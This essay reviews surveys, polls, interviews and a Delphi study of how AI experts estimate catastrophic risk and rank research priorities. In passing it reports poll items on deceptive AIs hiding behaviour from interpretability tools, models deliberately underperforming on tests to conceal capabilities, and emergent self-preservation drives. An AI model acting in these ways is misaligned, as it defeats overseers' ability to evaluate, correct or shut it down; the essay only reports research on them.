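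An organiser accepted the point about selection but thought the commenter had exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI (AI that does what its operators want, even if they want to seize power) did well. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading any memos, but did not have full data.

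The reply makes it less likely that the memos changed many minds. But it doesn't weaken the complaint about the guest list, because people who already shared a view would also have voted for memos defending it. The 73% is probably a fair measure of what the attendees thought, but a poor guide to the views of people who weren't invited.

Another commenter named five groups that care about existential risk and don't fit the cluster:

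- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- the Pause AI movement
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study the political and multi-agent side of safety
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter also objected to the word "leaders", because only a few people in each group really shape its thinking, and a survey of a whole gathering averages their views with everyone else's.

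More responses from people at MIRI would almost certainly have raised the median, and more from academics would probably have lowered it. So 25% could be about right for the wider community, but we can't tell from the survey. Opinion in that community is probably more spread out than the answers suggest.

The question about resources could also be read in two ways. Someone who wants existential risk work to grow could answer "more" for every area, while someone who assumes a fixed budget has to answer "less" for something, and misaligned AI is an obvious candidate if it already gets a large share. The survey averaged both kinds of answer, so neither the zero point on its scale nor a mean of −0.14 is very informative. The order of the areas is more informative. So is the split between people who expect AGI early and those who expect it late, unless the two groups read the question differently.

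### The Compassion Aligned Machine Learning polls

In another 2026 project, two groups answered the same questions about alignment and leaned in opposite directions on one of them. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on getting AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who answered privately. It then put those statements and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes across the 15 polls, an average of about 96 per poll.

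The scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement was that work on s-risks from AI, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. The forum's average was −1.2 and the panel's was +1.2.

Howie Lempel, a reader, objected to the make-up of the panel. By his count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML agreed that its panel leaned towards s-risks, but said it had helped to include people who had thought deeply about them.

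The panellists also disagreed with each other more about this statement than about any other. Their average of +1.2 comes from a total of about 17 points across 14 people, so replacing two who strongly agreed with two who strongly disagreed would have made the average negative. The forum readers weren't a neutral sample either, although CaML also advertised the polls on the website LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten.

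Both groups disagreed with the statement that s-risk research was on track, and only three of 73 forum voters agreed with it. The groups differed again on the statement that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's inner workings. Among forum voters, 84% agreed, but the panel was nearly neutral, at +0.4. An interest in animal suffering doesn't explain this difference as easily. Some panellists said the answer depended on details the statement left out.

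Forum voters were most divided on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Part of this division may be over what "neglect" means. CaML suggests that people who agreed meant neglect relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing the community with ordinary opinion.

These results probably come from the second of two monthly rounds. When CaML invited votes in that round, it promised a report comparing the panel with the forum. The four panellists it named all appear in the published results, and its notes on the wording fit the published statements. It mentioned 15 panellists rather than 14, so one may have dropped out. One reader replied that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on how CaML defined its terms.

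### Surveys from 2021

High estimates are not new in the AI safety community. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or had recently left OpenAI.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that each of two problems would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

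Answers varied a lot by employer. On the second question, the median was 70% among people from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. Some respondents also knew that he was worried about AI, which may have influenced their answers.

Another team surveyed 75 people at a wider range of organisations at around the same time. The median answer was only 10%, even though the question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, and so should if anything have led to higher numbers than Bensinger's.

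| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | The same loss from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Second team, around 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

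One explanation for the gap in 2021 is that Bensinger heard from more of his colleagues. Of the 27 people who told him where they worked, five were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. But the median answer to his second question is still 26% without the MIRI respondents and those who named no employer.

The answer format may have mattered too. Bensinger simply asked for a probability. The other team offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

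Because of these differences, the table can't show whether the community has become more worried since 2021. By the table's figures, a researcher who says 10% could be at the median of one survey of safety specialists and well below the median of another.

### McLean's interviews

Interviews are better than surveys for finding out what safety experts disagree about. McLean asked his 17 interviewees how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He asked them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to other people. Many had little confidence in their probability estimates or complained that asking for them was unhelpful.

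McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Alex Turner rejected much of the story about misaligned AI taking over, because language models usually understand what people want from a short request. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would lock in extreme inequality, to which she gave about a 5% chance.

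The interviewees disagreed about solutions as well. Seven emphasised regulation, but two others weren't enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way and one was against this. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the most popular research direction, with six in favour and two against. Some thought the community had made a mistake by calling for an unhelpful pause, and others thought it had ignored policy for too long.

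McLean looked for people with different opinions, so he probably heard more dissent than he would have from a random sample. But everyone he asked already accepted to some extent that AI is an existential risk. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, and nobody he approached there was available for an interview. His interviews show which disagreements exist among safety experts, but finding two sceptics among 17 people doesn't mean that 12% of the field is sceptical.

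### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A few days later, it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

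The more than 1,300 people who signed the statement asked only for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi strongly supports the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He says it attracted so many people because they could sign without thinking that the time to slow down had come or endorsing a particular view of the risks; the statement doesn't mention extinction.

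Signatories gave very different reasons for signing. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*, which includes 70 public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that the signatories don't agree with one another.

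People can also refuse to sign for opposite reasons. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement played down the danger. An employee who agreed with him might have declined because it was too weak, and a colleague because it was too strong, so both would be missing from the list.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi quotes, used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's employees had signed. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, or about 4% of all three together. The Google figure is particularly rough because the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud.

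These figures don't mean that the view is five times as common at Anthropic as at Google. Anthropic's employees had little reason to fear that signing would annoy their employer, since Amodei had signed and the company endorsed the statement. The organisers may also have reached more people at Anthropic. But across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some people evidently saw a downside to signing publicly.

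Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 100 people support a letter and all of them sign it. At the second, 900 support it, but most are busy, cautious or unaware of it, and only 100 sign. The companies supply the same number of signatures, although support is nine times as common at the second.

Surveys with low response rates have a milder version of this problem. Most people ignored the AI Impacts survey, but those who answered could say that the risk was 0%, whereas a petition can't record disagreement. If the signatories were sincere, the share of staff at the three companies who supported the request could be anywhere from roughly 4% to nearly all. The survey that Sandle reported in November is more direct evidence of opinion about an actual slowdown, since its respondents could presumably oppose one.

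The letter is also weak evidence of what the AI safety community thinks. Many of the signatories work on safety, but others are recruiters, salespeople and robotics engineers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views. Coxon had trained AI models rather than worked on safety, but several safety researchers publicly confirmed his claim about what his colleagues thought.

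Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic. Marks agreed that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction, and added that more senior employees are more concerned. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post).

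They agree less than they seem to. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can honestly say that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% covers the next ten years, while Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, which is much sooner. Axios points out that people inside an AI company may use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Much of the public argument was about motives. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a way to advertise how powerful Anthropic's models are, shortly before the company was due to sell shares. Coxon denied that his own post was a marketing stunt. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left after four months, before any of his equity vested, and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a good reason to think he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about how many of his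 colleagues agree with him.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton are three of roughly 5,600 people at their company, by Trask's count. All three work on safety, a field that people worried about AI are more likely to choose. Colleagues who disagreed had reasons to keep quiet, since few people want to contradict a co-worker about human extinction in front of millions of readers, especially while their employer is preparing to sell shares.

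Public statements can also understate how worried people are. A commenter on Bensinger's survey noticed that when he talked to people who might find high probabilities of powerful AI arriving off-putting, he gave lower ones than usual.

Some people appear in several of these sources. Hubinger and Nanda were among McLean's 17 interviewees and also signed the July letter, as did Coxon. Treating the interviews, the letter and the reaction to the resignation as independent evidence of what safety researchers think would therefore count some opinions more than once.

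The size of Coxon's audience is no better a guide. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings by people who left AI companies. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more hostile to AI in the meantime, partly because of data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

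A resignation also changes the group that people are trying to learn about. If four members of a team of ten are very worried and one of those four leaves, the share who are very worried falls from 40% to 33%. Outsiders who hear only about the resignation may well conclude that worry on the team is growing.

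## How do experts rank the risks and the research?

Researchers who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about what to work on. A problem's priority depends on at least four things: how likely it is, how bad it would be, how tractable it is (how much difference extra work would make) and how neglected it is (how little work it already gets). Two people might both call engineered pandemics a top priority, one because she thinks they are likely and the other because he thinks they are unlikely but easy to prevent. Later events won't directly show who was right about a priority, because nobody sees what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

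### Four ways to ask about priorities

Surveys can ask people about their priorities in at least four ways:

- **Rating:** People score each item separately, for example from 1 to 5. They can give everything a 5.
- **Ranking:** People put the items in order. This forces them to choose, but doesn't show how far apart the items are.
- **Dividing a budget:** People split a fixed sum between the items. This shows the gaps, but expensive items get more money than equally important cheap ones.
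- **Judging the margin:** People say which items should get more than they get now. Their answers depend on what they think each item gets now.

These methods can put different items first even when the same person answers. Suppose a researcher thinks that solving alignment would reduce the risk most. Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft comes a close second, but it needs costly hardware. Bioweapon evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, matter slightly less. They are cheap, but hardly anyone funds them. She might answer like this:

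| Area | Rating | Rank | Her split of $100 million | Current spending, as she sees it | Change she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 5 | 1 | $35 million | $50 million | −$15 million |
| Weight security | 5 | 2 | $50 million | $45 million | +$5 million |
| Bioweapon evaluations | 4 | 3 | $15 million | $5 million | +$10 million |

She rates alignment and security equally but ranks alignment above security. Security gets the most money, and evaluations get the largest increase. Someone who saw only the last column might think she considered alignment unimportant, and could easily make the same mistake with the Summit survey's score for misaligned AI.

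### How the Delphi study worked

The Delphi method collects expert opinion over several rounds without a meeting. It usually works like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send everyone the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and give their reasons.
3. The organisers show everyone the panel's answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts answer again and can change their minds.
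5. The organisers repeat the last two steps, then report the final answers.

Because nobody knows who gave which answer, experts have less reason to defer to a famous colleague. Reading other people's reasons can also clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question. But some experts may move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right.

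Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare 24 risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, other people's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The form already contained their earlier answers, so they only had to change the ones they had reconsidered. In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

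The team invited people from its own database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves. It could track responses only for the first two groups, in which 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panel is more specialised than AI researchers at large but broader than the AI safety community, since many members study problems such as discrimination, privacy or fraud.

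For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, from the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, sets out ten kinds of harm at each level. Three of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
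| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

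If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts used the highest level that applied. A $100 billion loss therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, which makes the study's probabilities a poor match for p(doom) estimates.

### Which risks came first and last

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

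| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The mean also hides what experts expect, because very different views can produce the same score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the team multiplied each level's number by its probability and added the results. Someone certain of substantial harm therefore gets a score of 3, as does someone who gives a 50% chance to negligible harm and a 50% chance to catastrophe.

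Misaligned AI isn't in the top five risks by mean severity, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information. So a researcher who considers misalignment one of the worst risks is closer to the panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe than to its mean severity ratings.

Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th of the 24 risks. AI welfare, meaning the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, also received low ratings. But the table of harms did not include harm to AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that experts think the subject is unimportant. Readers can look up the other risks in the interactive charts linked from MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings*.

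Experts gave even the lowest-ranked risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining these estimates, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they didn't ask experts for a combined probability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

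The risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private names an engineered pathogen as their main worry, but the Delphi study has no single category for that answer. As with the University College London list of worries, the ranking depends partly on how the researchers divided the categories. Competitive dynamics is particularly awkward because, as Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert who expects a race between companies to lead to a cyberattack might reasonably count the same harm twice.

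### How the experts' top concerns differed

The study also asked all the experts to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top choice received about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

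Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from this top five, while overreliance rose from 20th by severity to eighth among top concerns. The rankings may differ partly because different people answered. Only experts who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and each severity score comes from a different set of specialists. Everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming their top concerns, so that list is a fairer comparison of the risks, although many experts were choosing among subjects they knew less well.

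### How far the experts agreed

The study's main results describe agreement after the final round, so they don't show how much the feedback changed experts' minds. The team didn't set a threshold for consensus on severity, but it reports that experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially how likely catastrophe is. They also disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. In comments on misalignment, some experts predicted severe harm, while others denied that AI systems have goals of their own.

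Experts agreed more about who is vulnerable to the risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself. (Its paper gives the second threshold as 60% in one place and 50% in another.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of the gap, because "extremely vulnerable" is the top of the five-point scale. A median there means that about half the panel or more chose it, which nearly meets the second condition.

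There are good reasons to doubt that the probabilities are so high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million.

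Vasco Grilo raised another problem in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If the answer is "not much", AI may have become part of dangers that already existed. For example, criminals might use AI-written malware to cause a $100 billion loss in 2030 that they would have caused without AI anyway. The study collected estimates of the harm from each risk, but not of how much AI adds to it.

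These doubts matter more for the percentages than for the ranking, since an error that inflated every estimate equally would leave the ranking unchanged. But the errors probably aren't equal. For example, criminals already cause large financial losses through cyberattacks, so how much AI adds is a more pressing question for cyberattacks than for misalignment.

### The 2025 survey of research priorities

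In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about research that could address the risks, which the Delphi study didn't cover. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas, to assess them. Only 53 people (about 10%) responded, between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

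Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** An extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

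O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. These came first and last:

| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
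| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation (why very large networks can still generalise) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms (which solutions training tends to find) | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes (how training searches for good solutions) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

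Oversight of AI agents came fourth and evaluations of hacking ability fifth. The experts generally preferred practical ways to measure or monitor AI systems over theories of how these systems learn.

The exact rankings are sensitive to individual ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The bottom three areas also had three ratings each, and all belong to a category on the general theory of deep learning. The same three people may have rated them all, in which case the low scores could partly reflect strict raters. But these people had chosen the category because they knew about it, and experts seem more likely to overrate their own subject than underrate it.

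The sixth-place ranking, for work on detecting hidden capabilities, is better supported. Such capabilities include dangerous skills that a model conceals by doing badly on tests on purpose. Sixteen people rated this area, which scored 18.59, and they agreed with each other more closely than the raters of any other area on the survey's list of strongest consensus.

The rankings depend on the formula as well as the sample. Controlling access to model weights tied for third in importance, with a score of 4.75, but ranked 44th overall because its tractability score was 2.75. That low rank may only mean that $10 million isn't enough. Irregular's research agenda, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, shows a similar split. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and practices, while its most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

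The importance scale also has a low ceiling. Someone who thinks an area could prevent a disaster with 200 deaths can give it the top score of 5, so someone who thinks it could prevent human extinction can't rate it any higher. For a researcher who cares mainly about existential risk, this is probably the survey's biggest weakness.

### What the two studies can and can't compare

The Delphi study ranks problems, while the 2025 survey ranks possible remedies, so a person can put misalignment first on one list and hacking evaluations first on the other without contradiction. The results still partly match, since dangerous capabilities and weapons are near the top of the Delphi list and tests for dangerous capabilities are near the top of the survey's list.

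Power centralisation came fourth by severity in the Delphi study and second among the experts' top concerns. The 2025 survey included research on preventing AI from concentrating power, but too few people rated it for it to be ranked. All the areas under fairness, ethics and privacy are missing from the ranking for the same reason. A researcher who works on one of these areas can't conclude from its absence that her colleagues consider it a low priority.

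Neither study asked experts directly how neglected each area was. The 2025 survey comes closer, because its tractability statement is about an additional $10 million, which may be less useful in an area that already has plenty of money. But neither study asked experts to divide a budget, so neither shows which areas they would fund at the expense of others.

### Setting one's own ranking beside theirs

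A researcher can compare her views with the Delphi panel's by writing down her top three concerns before looking at the results, and then dividing 100 points for each risk she knows well. She has to use the study's definitions, including its rule about the highest level of harm.

Suppose that for dangerous capabilities she puts 30 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 15 on substantial, 10 on severe and 25 on catastrophic. Her mean severity is

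0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.80.

The panel's mean was 3.49, so by this measure she is less worried than the average expert. But she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, which is higher than the panel's 21.5%. She thinks AI's dangerous capabilities will probably do little harm by 2030, but could do an enormous amount. Both comparisons are with averages, so they don't give her percentile. To find that, she would have to count individual answers in the data Saeri and colleagues have published.

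To compare her views with the 2025 survey, the researcher should rate each area's importance and tractability separately, and compare each rating with the experts' average before multiplying the two into a promise score. An area she rates 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10. Another area could also score 10 with two middling ratings, but she would disagree with the experts about it for different reasons.

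She should also check how much the experts disagreed with each other. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, ranked 60th, with an average importance rating of 3.43 from seven people. If she gives it a 5, she is well above the average but agrees with at least two of the seven. The published average and variance are possible only if at least two people gave it a 5 and at least one gave it a 1.

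## Why do the groups disagree?

The median AI safety leader at the Summit in February 2026 put the risk at 25%, five times the median for AI researchers at large. Differences in wording and date explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Safety researchers may know arguments that most of their colleagues haven't come across. They may also have a different general picture of AI, or a different way of estimating the chance of unprecedented events. Or they may have gone into safety work because they were already worried.

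These explanations predict different things. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main cause, for example, explaining them should bring the groups together.

### Familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how well AI experts know the basic ideas of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey.

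One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if nobody switches it off and it has more money and computing power. This is why many safety researchers think an AI could be dangerous without a malicious goal. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and another 63% had at most heard of the term. Field's summary mistakenly describes the 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea.

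Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The survey is weak evidence for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It's also unclear whether knowledge leads to worry or the reverse, as with the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the risk. A job in AI safety could lead to both, by teaching someone the vocabulary and surrounding them with worried colleagues. And a sceptic who finds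 one article silly and stops reading will remain unfamiliar with the field because of their scepticism.

People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5% even among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

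Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. Only 87 people took part, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

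The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed listened to about an hour of argument. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from the audience and from Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the effect look larger than it was, because attendees chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose by about six percentage points.

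The attendees who knew the least changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. We would expect this if the arguments persuade people and the experts had already heard them.

But Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and initial estimates. If familiarity explained who was worried, the experts should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. The lack of a link may be due to who was in the audience, since someone who knows little about AI risk and isn't worried about it is unlikely to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

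The study had no comparison group or follow-up, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though they answered anonymously. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. So an hour of argument can change newcomers' answers on the same evening, but AI researchers might react differently.

### Tools and agents

Field thinks that the experts hold two distinct views of AI. On one, AI is a controllable tool: it won't have goals of its own, people can turn it off, and the talk of catastrophe is overblown. On the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will come to protect itself. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were the averages for six of them:

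| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
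| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

(Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.)

The groups disagree less about what AI will be like than Field's labels suggest. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives. The groups differed much more on whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI and whether AGI is close enough to worry about. Many AI researchers may therefore accept that AI will act like an agent but expect to be able to control it.

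Many respondents also held a mix of the two views. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since a risk can be both real and exaggerated.

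It's also unclear how much the two pictures explain. Anyone who believes we can always turn AI off will naturally think a catastrophe is unlikely, so Field's clusters partly restate the disagreement about risk. We would still need to know why people disagree about whether we can always turn AI off.

### Months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people would agree if they argued long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions, or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. Those who succeeded received money.

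The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI, and that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

Some participants blamed the format. One commented that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also knew most of his teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

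For its next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a smaller group, made up of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, using video calls as well as online discussion. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the study) and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

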